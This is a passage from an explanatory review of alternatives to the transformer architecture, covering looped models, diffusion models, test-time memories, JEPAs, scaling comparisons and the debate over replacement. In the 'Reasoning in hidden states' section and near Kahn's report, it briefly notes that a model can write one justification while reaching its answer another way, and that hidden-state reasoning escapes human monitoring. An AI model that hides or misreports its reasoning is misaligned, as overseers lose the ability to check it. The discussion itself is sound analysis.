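Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, found another way to offset the extra computation that looping needs. They began training with a quarter of the layers, copied layers to reach half and then the full number, and used the computation this saved to repeat the middle layers in the last stage. With 1.3 billion weights, the looped model averaged 27.5 on 22 tests, compared with 23.0 for an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on as many tokens with as much computation. As with Ouro, looping helped more with using information than with storing it. Accuracy on a test of tracking variables rose from 58 to 91 percent, while the score on a trivia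 test fell from 22.2 to 20.8.

Looping accounts for only part of that improvement. In a smaller version of the experiment, looping from the start lowered the loss from 2.78 to 2.76 with 20 percent more computation, while the gradual schedule reached 2.74 with no extra computation. The finished model also takes more computation to run than the ordinary one.

The benefit appears to level off as passes are added. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) fitted formulas to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss with 16. A formula in which the total benefit approaches a ceiling was more accurate than one in which it grows without limit. Still, a looped model with 1.3 billion weights matched the reasoning scores of an ordinary model with 2.9 billion when both used the same amount of training computation. The looped model needed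 more computation to run.

Z.ai's GLM-5.4 runs its middle layers twice, so looping has reached large open models. Two passes don't remove the theoretical limit on what a transformer can compute before it writes anything, because the number of successive steps is still fixed. A model that could add passes as its input grew might get past that limit.

### Looping when text is scarce

Adding weights to a model with little training text can make it overfit. Looping suits this situation because it adds computation without adding weights. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models that consist mainly of one block, run 16 or 24 times. The models' scores are averages over three tests covering grammar, knowledge of concepts, and predicting the last word of a passage.

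| Training text | Model | Weights | Passes over the text | Relative training computation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Standard | 28.7 million | 10 | 1 | 45.1 |
| 10 million words | Standard, trained longer | 28.7 million | 146 | 15 | 41.5 |
| 10 million words | Looped | 27.6 million | 10 | 15 | 45.8 |
| 100 million words | Standard | 1.22 billion | 10 | 1 | 63.5 |
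| 100 million words | Standard, trained longer | 1.22 billion | 50 | 5 | 56.7 |
| 100 million words | Looped | 404 million | 10 | 5.6 | 63.9 |

The looped models outperformed the standard models by less than a point while using several times as much computation. Using a similar amount of computation for more passes over the text made the standard models worse. But those models used ordinary weight decay, and Kim and colleagues had already shown that much stronger weight decay and ensembles make better use of repeated text. The experiment shows that looping can help when text is scarce, but not that it is the best option.

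Gülbahar and colleagues also found that half of the larger looped model's predictions had stopped changing by the 16th of 24 passes. An exit gate could therefore save some computation.

Two small models apply the same principle to puzzles. Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights, and the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, has about 7 million. Each takes a puzzle grid, repeatedly revises a hidden representation and a draft answer, and outputs a completed grid. A version of the smaller model without attention, trained on about 1,000 puzzles and many shuffled copies of them, solved 87 percent of a set of very hard sudokus, while a transformer that had to answer in a single pass solved none.

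In 2025, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32 percent on the test's hidden puzzles, compared with the roughly 40 percent its developers had reported on public ones. ARC Prize also replaced the model's two-part network with an ordinary transformer of similar size and found little difference. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly revising the answer. Neither model can use language, so these results are weak evidence about language models.

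### Reasoning in hidden states

When a model writes out its steps, people can read them and look for mistakes or bad intentions. Looped models instead hold their intermediate results as lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. So do models that feed their hidden states back in as if they were extra tokens, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) classes both kinds as latent reasoning models.

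*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two models that use such hidden "tokens". On logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed the hidden steps, so those steps often contributed little. Where the steps did matter, the researchers could recover the expected reasoning in up to 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers. They also developed a method that doesn't require the expected reasoning in advance, and it found a valid chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

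This is better than total opacity, but a person monitoring a model most needs to understand its failures. The results may also not apply to looped transformers, which have no separate hidden tokens to examine. Ouro can make a next-token prediction after every pass, which shows its most likely answer at that point but not how it got there. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record, since a model can write one justification and reach its answer another way. Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's intermediate predictions match its final answers more faithfully than written reasoning does. Even if they are right, those predictions reveal much less of the argument than a written chain of thought.

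### Filling in text in several passes

To train a masked diffusion model, a program hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the network predicts them from the rest, using attention in both directions. To write an answer, the model starts with the prompt and a row of blanks. It predicts every blank, keeps the predictions it gives the highest probability, and repeats with the remaining blanks.

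Filling in several tokens at once can be faster than writing them one by one, but the choices may conflict. Suppose the answer could equally well be "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the model picks each word independently, it produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling in one word before predicting the other avoids this, but takes an extra pass. As a compromise, many models write one block of tokens at a time and use diffusion inside each block. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) notes that with blocks of a single token, this becomes ordinary next-token generation.

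In 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, from scratch and found it competitive with Llama 3 of the same size. Later that year, Ant Group released LLaDA2.0, with up to 100 billion weights. In Ant Group's tests, the largest version scored about as well on average as Qwen3-30B, a smaller next-token model. Ant Group had converted that version from a model already trained on next-token prediction, so the result doesn't show that diffusion training alone works at that size.

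Diffusion models reportedly learn more from repeated text than next-token models do. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that they overtake next-token models when text is limited and computation is plentiful. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* reached the same conclusion. In its largest comparison, a diffusion model overtook a next-token model trained under the same conditions. Both had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times.

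A likely reason is that training hides different tokens each time a passage is repeated, so the model gets a new prediction task. A next-token model gets the same task every time and can memorise the answers.

If so, a next-token model could get much of the benefit by other means. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) tested this and concluded that most of the gain comes from randomly hiding input tokens, not from the diffusion objective. Next-token models trained with similar random hiding and stronger weight decay did as well or better. Xu and colleagues' gains from hiding some input tokens are consistent with this. The diffusion models' advantage also applies only when developers have to repeat text.

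Diffusion may still be worthwhile for speed, or for tasks such as editing the middle of a document. Its advantage in data efficiency seems to come from a training method that ordinary transformers can also use.

### Memories that learn while reading

Each delta-rule update is one step of gradient descent on a recall error. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues extended this idea by replacing the recurrent state with a small network whose weights change as the model reads. They called this method test-time training because the learning continues while the model is in use.

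A memory with only two weights might return w2 · max(0, w1 · k) for a key k. If both weights are 1 and the text links the key 1 to the value 3, the memory returns 1. Its recall error is 1 − 3 = −2, and its loss, half the squared error, is 2. The gradient on each weight is −2 × 1 = −2, so an update with a multiplier of 0.1 raises both weights to 1.2. The memory then returns 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and the loss falls to about 1.2.

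Titans, a design that Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the end of 2024, treats a large gradient as a sign of surprise. It also adds one term to the update that carries over part of the previous change and another that slowly shrinks old weights. Suppose each weight is 1.2 after a change of 0.2, and the memory already returns the right value for the next token, so the new gradient is zero. If half of the last change carries over and each weight shrinks by 5 percent, each weight becomes 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.24.

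Besides these small updates, the model goes through ordinary pretraining. Backpropagation sets the memory's starting weights and the weights that produce keys and values, accounting for how the memory will change during reading. In the usual setup, the memory returns to its starting weights for each new text, so the model can learn from a long document but doesn't automatically remember it in the next conversation.

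Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from Behrouz's group, treats a model as a set of learners that update at different speeds. The parts that update only after many tokens should keep what the faster parts overwrite. The group built a model called Hope this way and tested it with up to 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. Hope averaged 57.2 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 52.3 for a transformer of the same size. But the Titans memory alone scored 56.8, so the newer idea added little on these tests. The tests use short texts, where slow and fast memories have little opportunity to help.

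In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues described a test-time training model. It is a transformer whose attention covers only recent tokens, but some of its other layers keep learning by next-token prediction as it reads. When a version with 3 billion weights was trained on 164 billion tokens, its loss improved with longer inputs about as much as a full-attention transformer's did. At 128,000 tokens, it was 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Full attention was still far better at finding a specific detail in a long text. Changing weights during reading gives a model a more flexible summary of the text, but the summary still has a fixed size.

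Outside evidence on Titans is mixed. Google had not released the code, so Gavriel Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt the design for *Titans Revisited* (2025) and tested it on filling in hidden words, forecasting and recommendations. It didn't always beat established models, partly because it has to divide its input into chunks, but adding the memory consistently gave better results than attention alone.

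### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, has proposed joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA hides part of its input and predicts a representation of that part instead of the exact pixels or words. One network, the encoder, represents the visible part as lists of numbers. A second network uses these lists to predict the ones an encoder produces for the hidden part. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual lists.

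A JEPA's encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Similarly, a JEPA for text could give "couch" and "sofa" similar representations, so confusing them would add very little to the training loss, unlike in next-token prediction.

Under this objective, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by producing the same numbers for every input, but the representation would be useless. A common remedy is to produce the targets with a second encoder that receives no gradients and whose weights slowly follow those of the first.

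The encoder in Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is a transformer with up to a billion weights, trained by backpropagation on over a million hours of internet video. Meta then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and chooses those that should bring it closest to the goal. In two laboratories whose robots had supplied no training data, it picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of trials and a box in 65 percent. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a system that generated video.

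That is a good result for learning about the physical world from very little robot data. But the tasks were short and simple, and the system needed a picture of the goal for each step.

In language, JEPAs have so far mostly supplemented token prediction. LLM-JEPA, which Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero presented in 2025, keeps the ordinary token-prediction loss and adds a second one that trains the model to predict, for example, the representation of a piece of code from a description of what the code does. This improved accuracy on several tasks after fine-tuning, but it works most naturally where the data contain two versions of the same content.

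VL-JEPA, another 2025 model, takes in a video and a question and predicts a representation of the answer, which a small decoder turns into words when needed. In a controlled comparison, it had half as many trainable weights as a model trained to predict the answer's tokens and still did better. It has 1.6 billion weights and mainly describes and classifies visual input. Writing a long argument is a different problem because the exact wording and order of many sentences matter.

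### Two brain-inspired designs

The Dragon Hatchling, which the company Pathway introduced in 2025, represents a language model as a network of artificial neurons. As the model reads, connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, as in Hebbian learning. Mathematically, this is a form of linear attention with a very large state. Pathway trains the permanent weights by backpropagation. In the company's own tests, models with 10 million to a billion weights performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size trained on the same data. GPT-2 is an old design, so matching it is weak evidence that the Dragon Hatchling could replace current transformers.

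Sakana AI's Continuous Thought Machine, also from 2025, is further from a language model. Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, helped develop it. Each artificial neuron has its own small network that processes its recent history, and the model represents information by the timing between neurons. It can take more internal steps on harder inputs. The model uses attention to process its input and learns by backpropagation. Sakana tested it mainly on mazes, small algorithmic tasks and images. It classified 72.5 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, well below the best image models.

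## Arguments for and against replacement

None of these experimental models has replaced the transformer in frontier models, so people who expect a replacement have to argue from other evidence. Most can point to a real weakness in current models, but they have a harder time showing that the architecture causes it, because the training objective, the update rule or the data could also be responsible.

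### The brain as an existence proof

Patel starts from the data gap, which larger models alone wouldn't close. A brain is a physical system, so a machine could in principle learn from as little text as a person does. Patel concludes that a much better way of learning exists and that researchers haven't found it yet. Llion Jones also looks to the brain for ideas in his work on the Continuous Thought Machine.

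Estimates of the brain's computing power give the argument some support. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain, though he thought the figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. At that rate, twenty years of life comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D, training Chinchilla took almost the same number of operations, but it used 7,000 times as many tokens as the number of words Patel's adult has encountered. If Carlsmith is roughly right, a better learner wouldn't need more computation than developers already had in 2022.

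The best reply is that all this is true but leaves open which part of the machine should change. A brain differs from a transformer in its wiring, but also in its goals, its learning rule, its senses and what it inherits. Its existence shows that some combination of these works, but not which one matters. With better training recipes, an ordinary transformer can already learn as much from a small text as it once would have from about ten times as much text, so at least part of the gap comes from training, and the rest could come from any of these differences.

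A more data-efficient learner might also lose commercially if it needed years of contact with the physical world, as a child does. Developers might prefer a less data-efficient one that could train on internet text in a few months.

### Earlier architectures lost their place

Jones makes a different historical argument, about architecture. At a TED AI event in October 2025, he recalled that researchers spent the years before 2017 making small improvements to recurrent networks, most of which stopped mattering once the transformer appeared. He thinks people now refining the transformer may be in the same position. On this view, each dominant design looked permanent until something replaced it, so the transformer will probably be replaced too.

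Dominant methods in machine learning have been replaced before, but there are few cases, and they don't show when the transformer might be replaced. The LSTM was introduced in 1997, and language modelling moved away from it only after the transformer appeared in 2017. Backpropagation became popular in 1986 and still has no rival for training large models.

Transformers began to overtake convolutional networks at recognising images around 2020, but this apparent replacement was partly a change in training. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network with the newer methods used for transformers. This alone raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1 to 78.8 percent. After they also updated the design, still without attention, their networks matched or beat comparable transformers.

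### Known limits and Altman's bet

If the transformer has serious limits, a design without them could bring a large gain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told students at a Stanford hackathon in February 2026 that he would bet on another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as an admission that scaling won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

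That reading goes too far. A commenter on Marcus's post who watched the whole interview reports that Altman was answering a question about undervalued research fields. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) quotes him telling students that anyone now in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him calling bets against scaling language models "quite misguided". Altman evidently expects a better architecture but doesn't think AGI requires it.

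The transformer improved so much on the LSTM because it removed a limit on how much earlier text a model could use. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the first hundred or so tokens of a text about as well as transformers did. Beyond that point, transformers kept improving as they had more text to draw on, while LSTMs hardly improved. To make a comparable gain today, a new architecture would probably have to remove another such limit, but the hybrids tested so far mostly save memory or training data.

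Dubach thinks mathematicians have already proved that there is a limit to what transformers can do, but his evidence is mixed. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes invent facts. Their proof applies to any architecture, so a recurrent successor would have the same problem. Dubach also cites GPT-4's 59 percent accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers, but GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one can write out the steps or run a program. His better evidence is a proof that transformers tend to neglect the middle of a long input even before training. This tendency does come from the architecture, though training could still reduce it.

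The transformer's clearest architectural limit is the computation that attention requires, which grows with the square of the input length. Sparse and compressed attention have already removed much of that computation, so a successor has less to gain than the quadratic growth suggests.

OpenAI is nevertheless investing in the search. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, another inventor of the transformer, left Google in June to lead OpenAI's architecture research. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. His new job shows that OpenAI thinks architecture is worth studying, though he could spend his time improving the transformer rather than replacing it.

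### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun wants to replace much more than attention. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He still held that view in September 2026, according to the French outlet Alliancy. He argues that acting intelligently requires predicting the effects of one's actions, and that a system can't learn to do this well enough by reproducing text. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that learn how the world works from several kinds of sensory data and use that knowledge to plan.

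LeCun has also argued that errors must build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token had a 1 percent chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, a 1,000-token answer would almost never be right. But models now write long programs that work, so the chance must be far smaller in practice. A model can recover from a wrong step if it can detect and correct it.

Altman answers that the data clearly support continued scaling, and cites an OpenAI model that disproved a mathematical conjecture. He also concedes points that cover a good part of what LeCun cares about. He accepts that models of the physical world matter for robotics, and says language models still seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgment.

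LeCun's argument, even if correct, is against the training objective and the data, not the transformer. The encoder in V-JEPA 2, which Meta built on his ideas, is a transformer. Errors would accumulate just as much in a purely recurrent model that wrote one token at a time. Even if language models turn out to be a dead end, their successors could therefore still use transformers.

### Progress through 2026

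Defenders of the transformer can argue that if models keep passing tests that seemed far beyond them, there is little sign that the architecture has reached its limit, and so little reason to replace it. They can point to ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of it. By ARC Prize's figures, the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test was released in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. The programmer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the test's default software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own.

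This is strong evidence against the prediction that progress was about to stop. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because the companies with the best models don't publish their designs. Some of the gain also came from software outside the model. This software preserves the model's reasoning between requests and shortens long histories, and it accounts for the 37-point difference between Astra's two scores.

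Steady progress with transformers does not show that a rival would do worse, since recurrent networks were also improving until the transformer overtook them. Dubach writes that a large OpenAI model, released as GPT-4.5, reached GPT-4's level after a fifth of its training and gained much less from the rest. He thinks much of the progress since then has come from reward training and from letting models reason for longer. If so, changes in training have so far produced much of the improvement that people expected from a new architecture.

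### The Bitter Lesson

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton reviewed decades of work on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers built their knowledge of the problem into their systems, which helped at first. As computers got cheaper, general methods that could use more computation overtook those systems. People often conclude from this that developers should keep scaling transformers and ignore cleverer designs.

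Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues for general methods, not any particular network, so it doesn't imply that the transformer will last. The transformer displaced recurrent networks largely because it made better use of parallel chips, and another design could displace it in turn. Sutton himself objects to language models, partly because they start from human knowledge.

The lesson does count against designs that copy features of the brain without showing that they improve with scale. It might also favour different methods if developers run short of text while computers keep getting cheaper. Extra computation would then be most valuable to methods that could use it to learn more from the same data, as ensembles and repeated passes over the data already do to some extent.

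### The hardware lottery

Existing chips and software also make the transformer harder to replace. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available machines, whether or not it is the best. One of her examples is deep learning, whose main methods existed by the end of the 1980s but became practical only with graphics chips, which were first sold for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

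A new architecture has to compete with years of work on making attention fast. The MiniMax team returned to full attention partly because existing software handled the key-value cache better than recurrent states. In a 2025 interview with the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, Jones said that other architectures already work better in research papers, but that a replacement would have to be overwhelmingly better for the industry to give up a design it knows how to train and run.

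If Hooker is right, the transformer will be hard to displace, but its dominance is poor evidence of its merit. A better design may already exist but run badly on current chips. Researchers can lower this barrier by designing for the chips they have, as the Mamba-3 team did when it used idle capacity to write several key-value pairs at once. Kimi K3 also gave software developers a reason to support recurrent layers properly, which should help the next hybrid.

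### Absorbing the competition

Engineers may add a good idea from elsewhere to the transformer instead of replacing it. Shazeer and colleagues introduced a modern form of specialised sub-networks in a recurrent language model in 2017, and these are now common in large transformers. Looped layers may be the latest example. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune in September that OpenAI had used them in part of Astra, though Raschka treats this as a rumour. If engineers can add each useful feature to the transformer, a rival architecture has to offer something they can't add.

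Kahn also reports that some safety experts are alarmed because looping could let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. Raschka replies that ordinary layers also compute in hidden states and that a larger model would have the same effect. The worry applies to many possible successors to the transformer, and companies that rely on reading a model's written reasoning might hesitate to adopt a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

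The history of attention suggests that an older design can be replaced even after it absorbs a newer idea. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation network to help it with long sentences. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Today's hybrids could be a similar stage on the way to removing attention, although nobody has yet shown that a model can work without any attention layers and still have exact recall.

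### Using AI to search for architectures

In the same talk, Altman said that models are now smart enough to help find the new architecture. Automated search has a longer history, and so far it has mostly refined designs that people had invented. In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary program to modify a transformer's basic operations. The resulting model, Primer, was still a transformer, and most of its advantage came from two small changes.

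Recent systems use language models to propose the changes. Dubach describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster and shortened the whole training by 1 percent. Karpathy's AutoResearch, released in March 2026, lets an AI agent edit training code, run a five-minute experiment and keep whatever helps. It found about 20 improvements that together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11 percent, in code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. In 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues had a system run 1,773 experiments on architectures. It produced 106 new forms of linear attention, but these were variations on a known family because the system started from DeltaNet.

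Short experiments favour this kind of refinement. A search that compared LSTMs with transformers on texts of 100 tokens would have found little difference. A radically new design may also need new training settings and software before it works at all, so an agent that keeps only changes with immediate gains would discard it.

Dubach expects AI to speed up the change of architecture and is fairly confident that people won't design the next one without it. AI could help by writing fast software for unusual designs, which would weaken the hardware lottery, and by making it easier to test ideas that researchers would consider a waste of time. But the same tools also improve the transformer, and they will probably do that first unless someone deliberately uses them on unfamiliar designs.

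### The May 2026 debate

Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) announced a debate in San Francisco on 5 May. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, was to defend it against Jones, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI, a company that builds small, efficient models. Pathway billed the event as a tongue-in-cheek boxing match, with the volume of applause deciding the winner.

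Pathway makes the Dragon Hatchling, one of the challengers, and Pathway's chief executive was one of the event's two moderators. According to Pathway's *Who We Are*, Kaiser is an investor in the company. Jonathan Frankle, who has a public bet with Sasha Rush that transformers will still lead in 2027, is another. The event was closer to publicity than to an independent test, though investing in a rival is a sensible hedge and doesn't mean that Kaiser or Frankle has changed his mind.

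The proposed replacements still share features with the transformer. Pathway's Dragon Hatchling and Jones's Continuous Thought Machine both use forms of attention, and Liquid AI's LFM2 models, released in 2025, combine ten convolutional blocks with six attention blocks. Pathway reports that its design solved 97.4 percent of one test on which leading reasoning models scored close to zero. The company was still preparing its public benchmarks when it announced this, so the result is weak evidence of general ability.

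In *Learning Powerful Models*, a 2025 talk for OpenAI's forum, Kaiser described a shift from models that need enormous amounts of data to reasoning models that learn from less. This is a direct answer to the existence-proof argument, because the gain in data efficiency would come from how a model learns to reason. But reasoning models still need an expensive pretraining stage, so they don't yet show that a transformer can learn a language from as little text as a child.

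### Surveys and prediction markets

Few surveys have asked about architecture directly. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but respondents could have given that answer even if they wanted to keep the transformer and change its training. The survey also predates the results of 2026, which might have changed some minds.

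Manifold has a prediction market on a more precise question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* On 1 February 2026, it gave a probability of 51 percent. This is conditional on AGI arriving by 2049, because the market cancels all bets otherwise. Manifold bets use play money, so the price can be a poor guide if there are few traders, and the market's page didn't show how many there were.

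Whether the transformer is replaced may depend on definitions as much as on technology. The market counts a hybrid as a transformer only if attention layers hold more than half of the weights in the layers that mix information between tokens. It counts linear attention as attention, but not state-space layers such as Mamba's. Kimi K3 would probably qualify as a transformer because its recurrent layers are a form of linear attention. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers, probably wouldn't, even though Dao and Gu showed that Mamba-2 can also be written as a form of attention.

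## What would count as evidence of a successor

How a market's rules classify a new model doesn't show whether its design is better than the transformer. The last change of architecture, from the LSTM to the transformer, gives some idea of how large the difference should be and where to look for it.

### How far ahead the transformer was

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of weights, trained on the same web text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs matched the transformers only near the start of a text, so a test on single sentences would have shown almost no difference.

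Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation the transformer saved. They used a quantity called compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old design needs to reach the same loss as the new one. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of computation C:

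reducible loss = A / C^α

The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as computation increases. It was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so each tenfold increase in computation lowered the reducible loss by about 14 percent for LSTMs and 19 percent for transformers. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with computation. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

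Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without several refinements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. On this evidence, those refinements brought a roughly constant gain, while the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew with computation. A successor as important as the transformer should also bring a gain that grows with computation.

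The exact figures are uncertain. The models had fewer than 30 million weights and trained on stretches of only 128 tokens, which may understate the transformer's advantage on long texts. The comparison may also overstate the transformer's advantage, because the LSTMs' error signals went back only 32 tokens at a time and because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have rarely tried to scale LSTMs. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, all the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted amount to a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. That total would be 485 if the difference between the exponents were 25 percent smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger.

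*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results from 103 transformers and 127 other models instead of new experiments. It estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of the field's progress, although Gundlach and colleagues cite a factor of 60 from the same work. If the gain grows with computation, no single number can describe it, which may partly explain why the estimates differ so much.

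### Comparing two scaling curves

Suppose the transformer's exponent is 0.05 and a new design has a reducible loss 5 percent lower at every amount of computation. To match it, the transformer needs

(1/0.95)^(1/0.05) = (1/0.95)^20 ≈ 2.8

times as much computation. This is a constant gain, worth the same multiple to a student with one chip and a company with 100,000. It is valuable, but developers could get the same improvement from a bigger budget. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a gain of 2.8 is worth about nine months of growth.

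Now suppose a different challenger has a reducible loss 10 percent higher than the transformer's at some reference point, but an exponent of 0.06. Each increase in computation narrows the gap a little, and the challenger catches up when

(C/C₀)^0.01 = 1.1

where C₀ is the computation at the reference point. The solution is 1.1^100, or about 14,000 times as much computation. At 4.1-fold growth a year, that would take almost seven years.

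| Computation, relative to the reference point | Constant gain: loss compared with the transformer | Its compute-equivalent gain | Steeper curve: loss compared with the transformer | Its compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% lower | 2.8 | 10% higher | 0.15 |
| 100 | 5% lower | 2.8 | 5% higher | 0.37 |
| 14,000 | 5% lower | 2.8 | equal | 1 |
| 1 million | 5% lower | 2.8 | 4% lower | 2.4 |

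At the reference point, the second challenger only matches a transformer trained with about a seventh of the computation, so most researchers would reasonably abandon it. A curve would be much more informative than this single comparison, because a series of models covering a hundredfold range would show the gap halving.

But extrapolating a curve can also mislead, because a small error in the exponent greatly changes the result. If the challenger's true advantage were 0.009 instead of 0.01, it would need about 40,000 times as much computation to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues report a margin of error of 0.001 for their LSTM exponent, and they expect tuning and the choice of data to matter more than this error.

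Exponents from separate studies aren't directly comparable. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 for a transformer, while Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer. That difference is more than twice the difference between LSTMs and transformers in the same experiment, so a fair test requires training both designs on the same data.

### Why small tests mislead

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models from ten architectures and found that the best architecture changed with model size. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, which combines attention with convolutions and was designed by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size, its loss was higher (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used slightly more computation.

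Performer, a form of linear attention, improved much less with size. Its loss fell from 2.23 at the "base" size to 2.16 at "large", while the transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. Overall, the ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although other designs beat it at particular sizes.

A large model can also perform poorly because of how researchers scaled it up. In the same study, the biggest Switch Transformer, which sends each token to one of many sub-networks, had a higher loss than the next size down. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled it badly. Specialised sub-networks are now common in large models, so it would have been a mistake to reject them because of that result.

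Unequal tuning can create a similar illusion. Older LSTM recipes used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. When Gundlach and colleagues tried the recommended dropout on a small LSTM, its loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. If their fitted LSTM curve holds at that size, removing dropout helped as much as using about eight times more computation. That is as large as the gap they measured between LSTMs and transformers at small scale. A researcher who spends months tuning a new design and an afternoon tuning the old one could easily mistake the effect of tuning for a breakthrough.

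The gains from different improvements also don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested several improvements separately and multiplied the gains to predict a total of 21.7, but the combined model's gain over the LSTM was only 7.9. A new component that helps an old transformer may therefore add little to a current one that already has other improvements.

Average loss can hide a serious weakness. The Allen Institute for AI compared Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid token by token in *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026). The hybrid's loss was about 0.04 lower on nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning, and about 0.02 lower on words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost disappeared when the next token completed a phrase that had already appeared in the passage.

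Ai2 also compared a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid, each with a billion weights. On meaningful words that weren't repeats, the recurrent model did better than the transformer but not as well as the hybrid. On repeated tokens, it did worse than both. If a recurrent model's loss were 0.02 lower than a transformer's on the 90 percent of tokens that are new, and 0.15 higher on the 10 percent that repeat something, its average loss would be 0.003 lower. It would look slightly better overall even though it was much worse at copying.

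Tay and colleagues found larger mismatches between loss and ability. The biggest Funnel Transformer had the same loss (1.61) as an ordinary transformer one size smaller. After fine-tuning, it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the ordinary transformer scored 78.3.

### Tests for each kind of change

The mildest claim is that engineers will keep modifying the transformer. Current models with sparse attention and specialised sub-networks already confirm this, so it needs no new test.

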